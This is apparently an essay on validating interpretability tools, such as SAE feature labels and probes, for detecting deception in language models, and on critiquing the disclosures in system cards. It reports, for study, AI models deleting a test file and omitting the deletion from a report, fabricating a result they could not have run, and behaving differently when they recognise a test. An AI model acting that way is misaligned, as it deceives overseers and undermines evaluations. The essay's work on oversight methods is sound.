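Language models can carry out some of the human tests at a much larger scale. In *ProxAnn*, the judge sees 15 keywords and seven documents from a topic and writes a label. It then rates how well other documents fit the label, and compares them to decide which are the most typical. If the topic is good, documents with a high proportion of the topic should get high ratings. This tests the label on documents the judge had not seen when it wrote the label.

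Hoyle and colleagues collected judgments from people on the same task and found the best language models "statistically indistinguishable" from a human annotator. But a model could match a typical annotator and still be an unreliable judge when people agree only weakly with each other, as they did on topics from congressional bills. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, people's ratings scored 0.31 to 0.37 for those topics, compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for Wikipedia topics.

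The language models' task also differed somewhat from the human task, because the models compared two documents at a time while people ranked seven at once. The models' ratings were averages over five repetitions, which would remove some of the random variation found in a single person's ratings.

Borderline cases seem to be harder for these judges. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) had several language models rate how clearly passages expressed a given concept, and compared their ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini's ratings matched for 93.4% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as unrelated and 79.3% of the clear examples, but only 44.8% of the partial ones. The comparison is between models, not with people, but near misses will often be borderline, so those ratings are the most important to check by hand. *FADE* also warns of a possible language bias, where a judge might describe an English-language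 feature only by its concept but add the name of the language when the text is in another one.

Tan and D'Souza test language model judges by planting known errors in topics, such as a word that does not belong, and checking whether the judges find them. A reviewer can similarly test a judge on passages whose correct rating is known.

Neither a person nor a language model can always tell from a passage alone whether it is deceptive. The same false sentence could be a lie, a mistake or a line in a play. The answer has to come from how the experimenters set up the case, including what information they gave the model being tested and what they asked it to do.

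### Good features with bad labels

When a label fails a test, the fault may lie with the label, the feature or both. *FADE* uses four scores to help tell these apart:

- **Clarity:** A language model writes new passages from the label. The score is high if they activate the feature more strongly than random passages do.
- **Responsiveness:** A language model rates real passages for the concept. The score is high if passages that clearly express it activate the feature more strongly than passages that don't.
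- **Purity:** As before, this is high if the passages with the strongest activity express the concept.
- **Faithfulness:** The experimenters change the feature's activation while the model writes. The score is high if this makes the model produce more text related to the concept.

One feature in the study responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with two wins under their belt", but its label was just "belt". Real passages that activate the feature do contain the word, so responsiveness and purity were high. Clarity was low because a language model asked to write new passages about belts will mostly write about clothing. The feature only needed a more precise label.

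Puri and colleagues found a whole cluster of SAE features with this pattern in Gemma Scope. They then compared the existing public labels with new ones from their own procedure:

| Dictionary size and labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 features, public labels | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 16,000 features, new labels | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
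| 65,000 features, public labels | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 65,000 features, new labels | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The new labels improved the first three scores without any change to the SAEs, so the old labels were at least part of the problem. Some of the improvement may be specific to these tests, because the researchers had used FADE to refine their prompts. Labels for the larger dictionary scored lower, perhaps because its features represent narrower concepts, which are harder to describe exactly.

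Relying on one score can hide such problems. Puri and colleagues also examined labels from an explainer trained to do well on the simulation score. The 10% of features with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. As with coherence, a score becomes less informative once developers optimise for it.

For the "deception" feature, low clarity with high purity would suggest that the label is too broad. The feature might respond only to broken promises, for example. The reviewer should then write a narrower label and repeat the tests. Low purity means that many of the passages that activate the feature most strongly do not fit the label. If no other label fits them either, the feature probably combines several concepts, and rewording the label won't make the feature a measure of deception. Both scores depend on which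 passages are sampled, so the reviewer should repeat the tests with new samples.

### Predicting behaviour in new cases

The unemployment comparison in the Austrian study tested a topic against something outside the texts. The equivalent for a "deception" feature is to use it to predict whether the model will deceive someone in cases that nobody used to find or label the feature. If the reviewer found the feature in a hidden-role game, it might only track something about the game, so the new cases should be of a different kind, such as sales conversations or reports on failed software tests.

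This test is necessary because, in DeLeeuw and colleagues' experiment, features with "deception" in their labels stayed inactive through most of the lies. But a small test can overstate how reliably a feature detects lies. If the feature is active in ten out of ten lies, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, by the same calculation as for repeated runs.

False alarms matter even more when deception is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are deceptive, and the feature is active in 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 90 deceptive answers and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of the flagged answers are deceptive. The feature could still help the reviewer choose which answers to read, but its activity in one answer would be weak evidence that the model lied.

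The reviewer should also compare the feature with a classifier given only the text of the conversation. If that classifier predicts deception equally well, the feature may be tracking clues in the text, and it adds little evidence about the model's internal reasoning.

A label can be right even when a prediction based on it fails. Bernhard and colleagues did not expect a strong correlation for the unemployment topic, because politicians might also talk about unemployment when it is unusually low. Similarly, a feature might be active when a model considers lying but then answers honestly. It would give false alarms as a lie detector, even though it represents something about deception. Testing it on cases where the model has a reason to lie, but sometimes doesn't, could help separate these possibilities.

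### Intervening on the feature

FADE's faithfulness score compares the share of outputs that express the concept when the feature is switched off, $R_0$, with the highest share at any of the other settings, $R_{\max}$:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}.$$

If 10% of outputs express the concept with the feature off and 40% do at the most effective setting, the score is $0.3/0.9 = 0.33$. The averages for SAE features in the table above were only 0.13 to 0.17. Because the score uses the best of several settings, chance alone can raise it. A reviewer could avoid this by choosing the setting on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another.

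The label also affects this score, because it determines what counts as an expression of the concept. Labels based on the words a feature promotes in the output had an average faithfulness of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for labels based on the passages that activate it. But the output-based labels were much worse on clarity, at 0.38 compared with 0.57. A feature may therefore need separate descriptions of what activates it and its effect on the output.

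For "deception", the standard version of the test measures the wrong outcome. If a stronger feature makes the model write about fraud and betrayal, faithfulness rises even if every statement is true. The reviewer should instead measure whether the model deceives anyone:

1. Find cases in which the model knows the truth but misleads the user, and turn the feature down. If the feature contributes to deception, more of the answers should become honest.
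2. Find similar cases in which the model is honest, and turn the feature up. More of the answers should become misleading.
3. Repeat both steps with random features of similar strength, because any large change to the activations can cause errors.
4. Check that the model can still answer simple questions and write fiction. A model that has become incoherent has not become dishonest.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not check whether the altered text remains grammatical and meaningful. It also tends to miss features that suppress a concept.

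The transcoder study that required a switch between revealing and concealing a secret key came closer to testing behavior. But a feature might control whether the model mentions the key and have nothing to do with deception more generally. The reviewer would need to see the same effect in other kinds of deception before using the broader label.

If turning the feature down does not reduce deception, other features may have the same effect, as happens when a pooled set contains several copies of it. The feature could also detect deception without causing it, in which case it might still be useful for monitoring. But if it activates on stories about lying and not on the model's own lies, and adjusting it changes only the subject of the text, the reviewer should rename it "text about deception" and stop using it to judge whether the model was honest.

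## Reporting an oversight finding that rests on discovered concepts

If the "deception" feature passes these tests, the reviewer can use it to make a claim about the model, for example that the feature is active more often when the prompt promises that nobody will read the conversation. This claim will be part of the safety judgement, so the reviewer has to check both the claim and the feature in every run.

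A high reappearance rate for the feature is not enough to show that the finding is stable. If 90% of runs contain a match and the difference points in the reported direction in 80% of those, the finding holds in only 72% of all runs.

### Repeating the whole calculation

A finding can change between runs because each run divides the same material differently. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether liberal or conservative blogs write more about the economy. In this invented example, the figures are shares of all the words on each side:

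| Topic | Liberal blogs | Conservative blogs |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis | 6% | 3% |
| Taxes | 2% | 6% |
| Both in one broad topic | 8% | 9% |

If a run produces only the crisis topic, liberals appear to write twice as much about the economy as conservatives. If it produces only the tax topic, conservatives appear to write three times as much about it as liberals, and a run with the broad topic shows almost no difference. All three topics could reasonably be labeled "economy".

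In *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data*, Roberts, Stewart and Tingley fitted a 100-topic model 685 times to the same 13,246 political blog posts. They compared the topics across runs and re-estimated each topic's partisan difference in every run. Some topics matched much better than others, and the estimated partisan differences varied too.

A confidence interval from one run would not include this variation. It shows how much the partisan difference might change with a different sample of posts, holding the topics fixed. An interval for the "deception" feature likewise omits the variation between dictionaries if the reviewer calculates it from only one.

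### Discovering on some transcripts and measuring on others

A second problem, which repeated runs don't solve, is that the reviewer may have chosen the feature because it gave a striking result. Suppose a reviewer tests 1,000 features on 50 honest and 50 deceptive transcripts, and each feature is unrelated to deception and active at random on half of the transcripts. On average, a feature will classify 50% of the transcripts correctly, but the best of the 1,000 will typically classify about 66% correctly, then fall back to about 50% on new transcripts.

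Social scientists avoid this by splitting the data. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami et al., 2022) recommends discovering the categories on one part of the texts and estimating effects on the other. Researchers can revise the categories as often as they like on the first part. They then fix the rule that assigns texts to categories and apply it to the second part.

The split also prevents a problem specific to experiments, because it fixes the rule for categorizing answers beforehand. If researchers discover topics from everyone's answers at once, the topics depend on what all the participants wrote, so giving one person a different question can change the category of another person's answer.

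In *Text as Data*, Grimmer, Roberts and Stewart (2022) argue for separating discovery from measurement as a general principle. They hold that a collection of texts has no single correct set of categories and that any method can give a researcher a useful idea. The researcher must then show that the resulting measure works.

For a language model, the fixed rule can be a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations. If $x_t$ is the activation vector on token $t$, the probe gives the transcript the score

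$$s = \max_t \,(w \cdot x_t + b),$$

and flags it if $s$ exceeds a cut-off. The vector $w$ could be the feature's encoder vector, or the reviewer could train it on known lies. Before looking at the second set of transcripts, the reviewer writes down:

- $w$, $b$, the cut-off, the layer and the version of the model
- what counts as deception, with borderline examples
- the expected direction of the difference, and the smallest difference that would matter

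In a TopK SAE, a feature's activation also depends on whether other features are stronger, so a probe that uses only the encoder vector will not behave exactly like the feature. The reviewer has to test whichever one the report will mention.

Splitting the transcripts by scenario is safer than splitting them at random. If both parts contain rounds of the same hidden-role game, a probe that only recognises the game could do well on both. The second part can be used for only one test, so if the reviewer changes the label after seeing the result, the new label needs to be tested on a third set of transcripts.

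A fixed probe always gives the same activations the same score, so for some claims it makes repeated SAE runs unnecessary. If the probe detects 90% of lies in new scenarios with few false alarms, it is a useful lie detector even if no other SAE would have led the reviewer to it. Similarly, if adding a certain vector makes the model lie more often than adding random vectors does, that is a fact about the model, however the vector was found.

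Repeated runs are still necessary for claims about the discovered concepts themselves, such as "the model has a distinct feature for deception" or "these are the main concepts active during the answer". The second claim depends on the whole dictionary, so no single probe can replace it.

### A worked audit

Suppose the reviewer found the "deception" feature in one SAE, wrote down the claim about private conversations, and then trained ten more SAEs. Seven of them contain a match. The reviewer measures the share of transcripts in which the feature is active, with and without the promise of privacy:

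| Run | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | +14 |
| 2 | +12 |
| 3 | +11 |
| 4 | +9 |
| 5 | +8 |
| 6 | +6 |
| 7 | −4 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | No match |

The average over the seven runs is 8 points, with a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 13.5. This leaves out the three runs in which the reviewer could not make the comparison, so if the reviewer reported only the average, readers would think the finding was well established. The finding held in six of the ten runs, and the Wilson interval for that rate is 31% to 83%.

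Counting the three missing runs as zeros, which would lower the average to 5.6 points, would also be wrong, because a run without a match doesn't show that the promise of privacy has no effect. The same activity may be spread over several features in those runs. The reviewer could check this by training a classifier for known lies on all the features of each unmatched SAE, then comparing its scores with and without the promise. A difference would support a broader claim about deception, but not the claim about a single feature.

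The interval around the average is also too narrow because all seven runs used the same transcripts. Suppose there are 200 transcripts with the promise and 200 without it, and the feature is active in 30% of the first group and 22% of the second. Sampling error in the transcripts alone gives an interval of about −1 to 17 points around the 8-point difference. Retraining the SAE can't reduce this error, because an unusual set of transcripts affects every run. With 1,000 transcripts in each group, the interval would be about 4 to 12 points. The reviewer would therefore learn more from new transcripts than from another ten SAEs.

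The ten runs exclude the original run, because the reviewer chose the feature in that run. If the original had been one of the ten, the feature would have matched in six of the other nine runs and the finding would have held in five.

The reviewer could word the result like this:

> We trained ten new SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Seven contained a match for the "deception" feature, and three did not. In six of the seven, the feature was active 6 to 14 percentage points more often when the prompt promised privacy. In the other, it was active 4 points less often. All the runs used the same 400 transcripts, which are too few to rule out a chance difference. We treat the result as a reason to test the model further.

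This takes a few more lines than "the model's deception feature is more active when it believes it is unobserved". The shorter version also includes the untested claim that the model believed the promise.

### When no concept turns up

A single run can't support a finding that an SAE contains no feature for deception, or that no such feature was active. If a concept has a feature in half of all runs, one run will miss it half the time.

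More runs help, but slowly. By the same calculation as for a perfect record of matches, the upper limit on the reappearance rate after $N$ runs without the concept is $1 - 0.05^{1/N}$:

| Runs without the concept | The rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |

The rate describes only the SAEs, so the model could use a concept even if its rate were zero. Every SAE could miss the concept because it is rare, because more specific features absorb it, or because the dictionary is too small.

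The text searched also affects which features are found. Van der Ben and colleagues found that 258 of the Pythia features in their sample were active at least once on a large mixed collection of texts, but only 215 were on Wikipedia. When they required exactly ten active passages per feature, they lost 51% of the features on Apertus-8B. A search that drops features with too few examples could discard the "deception" feature before anyone reads its label.

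An empty search can prove little, as a training episode in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows. The model had to make five failing tests pass. Its fix broke another test, and it deleted that test's file without mentioning the deletion in its final report. An activation verbalizer, a tool that describes activations in words, produced descriptions about a grader on about 10% of the tokens, including "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'". The SAE had an active feature for self-aware rule-breaking, but Anthropic found no SAE evidence that the model was aware of a grader. Anthropic suspects that the SAEs "may simply not be large enough to have learned the relevant feature".

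That explanation is plausible, and it was sensible not to treat the missing feature as reassurance. But the verbalizer could also have been wrong, since Anthropic warns that it may invent details. If the SAE's size can explain every missing feature, a missing feature can never count against another tool's description. Planting the concept in a copy of the model would help by showing how often the SAE has a feature for it.

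Such a test also lets a reviewer calculate how much an empty search should lower the probability that the model has the concept. Suppose the reviewer starts at 20%, and the search never reports a concept that isn't there. An empty result lowers the probability to about 5% if the search finds planted versions 80% of the time, but only to about 18% if it finds them 10% of the time. The report should therefore say "our search, which found a planted version in eight of ten runs, found no such feature" rather than "the model has no such feature".

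### What developers disclose

System cards are the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from 2025, includes evaluation tools from research on model internals "for the first time". Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that, in one evaluation, features related to artificial or test-like situations became active when researchers gave the model emails designed to lead it to commit blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

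If a model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

The 2026 cards use several such tools, and they disclose quite a lot about some steps and little about others. The table compares the methods, monitoring and evaluation-awareness sections of the Mythos Preview card with the section on model internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ in their safeguards:

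| | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main tools | SAE features, activation verbalizer, probes | Natural language autoencoder (NLA) |
| Model analysed | Various early versions | An early snapshot |
| Repeated training of the tool | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dictionary size | Not stated | Does not apply |
| Who or what wrote the labels or descriptions | Not stated for SAE features | The NLA |
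| Evidence shown to readers | Passages that activate the feature and words it promotes | Excerpts with the NLA's descriptions |
| Checks | Steering, comparison between tools, human review | Human review |

Work marked "Not stated" may still have been done. The methods section of the Mythos Preview card describes "a sparse autoencoder" trained on one middle layer, while a later passage mentions "limitations of our SAEs". Anthropic may have trained several and compared them, but readers can't tell, so they can't give the company credit for it.

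The monitoring method in the Mythos Preview card is more explicit. Anthropic started with a list of concepts, including deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by means the designers did not intend). An automated system built pairs of contrasting texts to find a feature for each concept. The researchers flagged every training transcript in which a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set, and Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers removed groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it, and people read the most worrying of the rest.

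Much of this is good practice. The concepts came first, the cut-off is clear, and the filter deals with the difference between text about deception and actual deception. But the researchers also added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts, and a fair test of those features needs new transcripts.

The cut-off also produces many false alarms by design. Each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts, so if 50 features did so independently, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag. That is acceptable for choosing what to read, because the later steps remove most of the flags. But the section doesn't report how many transcripts each step removed, so a reader can't estimate how often a "strategic manipulation" flag was correct.

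The same card gives confidence intervals for experiments in which researchers changed the model's activations and measured how often it took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The intervals cover variation between scenarios, but not the variation that could come from retraining the SAE or recalculating the vectors. A feature's label also didn't always predict the effect of strengthening it. Strengthening features related to breaking rules sometimes increased bad behaviour and sometimes reduced it, perhaps by making the model more likely to treat an action as wrong.

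Anthropic also compared two ways of detecting whether the model privately recognised a test: the activation verbalizer and a probe based on the average difference between two sets of prompts. The company reports that the probe was "somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated" with the verbalizer's results. This disclosure is useful because it shows that the measured rate of test awareness depends on the tool.

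The card then presents four examples in which the researchers had more confidence because both tools flagged them. Even if the two tools' results were unrelated, the probe's strongest 5% of turns and the 7.6% of turns with signs of test awareness would overlap in about 4 of every 1,000 turns. Publishing the actual overlap beside this figure would show whether the tools agree more often than expected by chance. A separate control is more convincing, because only seven of about 2,700 turns from ordinary internal use, or roughly 0.3%, showed hidden signs of test awareness.

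By July 2026, when Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, it was using an AI investigator equipped with an NLA, and it used the same method for Mythos 5.1. The investigator looks for places where the NLA's descriptions differ from what the model wrote or did. For Mythos 5.1, this produced ten patterns of behaviour, including "fabrication awareness". In the example of this pattern, the model rewrote a browser game's computer opponent and reported that one version had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. At the tokens where it made this claim, the NLA's descriptions included the statement that the model "never actually ran it in the session".

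The missing code tool is enough to prove that the model made up the result. The NLA is evidence only for the further claim that the model was aware of this. The NLA's description could also reflect the fact that nothing was run in the conversation, without the model being aware that it was misleading the user. Bazzani and Mossing found large seed noise on a similar test, which is a particular reason for caution.

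The section doesn't give the number of transcripts or how often each pattern occurred. By contrast, the behavioural tests in the same card used about 4,100 investigations per model, with two AI investigators, and Anthropic reports confidence intervals for them. Anthropic does not treat the ten patterns as signs of significant misalignment, so the missing figures matter less than they would if its judgement depended on them.

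Short summaries lose even more detail. In the executive summary of its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that the model's "internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". Anthropic is right to hedge with "appear", but a reader of the summary can't tell whether the doubt concerns the number of transcripts, the tool or the interpretation. If the researchers measured a probe's accuracy, Anthropic could have written "A probe separated test transcripts from real ones with an accuracy of X%", which is just as short.

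All these documents come from one developer, which publishes unusually detailed accounts of this work. They show what a reader of a detailed card can and can't check, but they aren't evidence of what other companies do.

### How much agreement a decision needs

Van der Ben and colleagues ask for a lift of at least 2 and an ICC of at least 0.5 before anyone relies on label scores. They describe passing both as a minimum condition for reliable comparisons, which doesn't guarantee that the scores are valid. They accept that a lower ICC may be enough for some applications. Chuang and colleagues also tie the threshold in TopicCheck to the consequences of a wrong conclusion, a principle they take from the content-analysis specialist Klaus Krippendorff.

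A simple calculation shows how much the consequences can matter. Let $q$ be the probability that a finding is true, $C_F$ the cost of acting on it if it is false, and $C_M$ the cost of ignoring it if it is true. Acting is the better choice if

$$q > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

The same tool can be reliable enough to justify running extra tests but far too unreliable to justify skipping them. Suppose the finding is that the model may be deceiving users, and acting on it means a week of extra tests. If ignoring real deception would be 50 times as bad as spending a week on tests, the reviewer should run them whenever $q$ is above 2%. Now suppose the finding is that the model shows no sign of deception, and acting on it means skipping those tests. Acting on a wrong finding would now mean missing real deception, so $q$ has to be above 98%.

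The reappearance rate is not the same as $q$, because a finding can recur in every run and still be wrong. But a low rate puts a limit on how confident anyone should be in a claim about the concept. These levels seem reasonable as a starting point, although no study has tested them:

| Use of the finding | Runs | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which transcripts to read | One | Example passages |
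| Supporting a claim in a safety report | About ten, with every result listed | New transcripts, near misses and random controls |
| Dropping another safeguard | Ten or more, nearly all in agreement | A known detection rate for planted cases, and support from a method that uses no SAE |

The reviewer should set the required level of agreement before seeing the results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic's biological tests for its November model lack this kind of clarity. The results were somewhat higher than before but "not yet high enough", and readers don't know what result would have been high enough. A reviewer who sets the level after seeing the results invites the same complaint.

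### A one-page report form

Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues found that topic modelling has no standard form for reporting validation. Papers on new topic models often don't discuss repeatability. For automatic labels, van der Ben and colleagues offer a checklist with five fields: the corpus, the sampling of passages, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. The checklist is short enough for people to use, but it leaves out the scorer. It also covers only the labelling, so researchers could complete every field with labels from a single SAE.

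TopicCheck, by Chuang and colleagues, fills part of the gap by comparing many runs, allowing a topic to have no match, showing the results for each topic and letting the user set the threshold. The form below combines both sources. The rows marked "synthesis" draw on the evidence in earlier sections, and no established standard supports them.

| Item | What to report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | One sentence with the direction and size of the effect, and the result that would have counted against it | Synthesis |
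| Decision | What the finding will affect, and the agreement required, set in advance | TopicCheck |
| Model | Version and layer, and whether it is the released version | Synthesis |
| Concept runs | Number of runs, what varied between them, dictionary size and sparsity | TopicCheck for repeated runs, otherwise synthesis |
| Matching | Measure, rule, cut-off and chance level | TopicCheck for the cut-off, otherwise synthesis |
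| Reappearance | Runs with a match out of all runs, with an interval | Synthesis |
| Effect | The result in each run, including runs without a match | Synthesis |
| Corpus | Name, size and type of text | Van der Ben and colleagues |
| Sampling | Number of example passages and how the software chose them | Van der Ben and colleagues |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a warning if there was only one | Van der Ben and colleagues |
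| Explainer and scorer | Name and version of each | Van der Ben and colleagues for the explainer, synthesis for the scorer |
| Score stability | ICC, lift or both | Van der Ben and colleagues |
| Validation | Tests on new transcripts, near misses and random controls, including failed tests | Synthesis |
| Missing concepts | How often the search finds a planted concept | Synthesis |

"Not done" is an acceptable entry in any row, and it removes the uncertainty that readers of the system cards face. A team that did the work but can't publish the details, for example because the dictionary size is confidential, can write "done, not published".

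The "Reappearance" and "Effect" rows probably matter most, because readers can't reconstruct them from anything else. In the worked audit, the "Reappearance" entry would be "7 of 10", and the "Effect" entry would list the seven differences, with the other three runs marked "no match".

### The cost of repeated runs

Developers may object that they don't have the money or time to repeat this work on their largest models. The objection has some force, because an SAE with tens of millions of features is expensive to train even once, and a developer may have only weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

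But nobody has to retrain the language model. Part of the compute for training an SAE goes to running the language model over the training text to produce activations, and several SAEs can learn from the same activations at the same time. If producing the activations took 60% of the compute for one SAE, training ten together would take $0.6 + 10 \times 0.4 = 4.6$ times as much compute as training one. All ten would see the data in the same order, so it should be noted on the form that only the seed varied.

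Storing the activations is an alternative, but a billion tokens with 8,192 numbers each, at two bytes per number, would take up about 16 terabytes.

Developers can also save money by doing fewer repeat runs. Most features never appear in a safety judgement, so they don't need a reappearance rate. For features that do appear, a single-run predictor and two extra runs are a useful first check. Repeating the runs on a smaller model is a poor substitute because the share of unstable features varies so much between models and layers.

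If even two extra runs are too expensive, the developer can turn the feature into a fixed probe and spend the money on new transcripts with known answers. Testing the probe on those transcripts gives better evidence for a claim such as "this detector finds most lies" than retraining the SAE would. The developer would have to drop claims about which concepts the model has, or report them as the result of one run.
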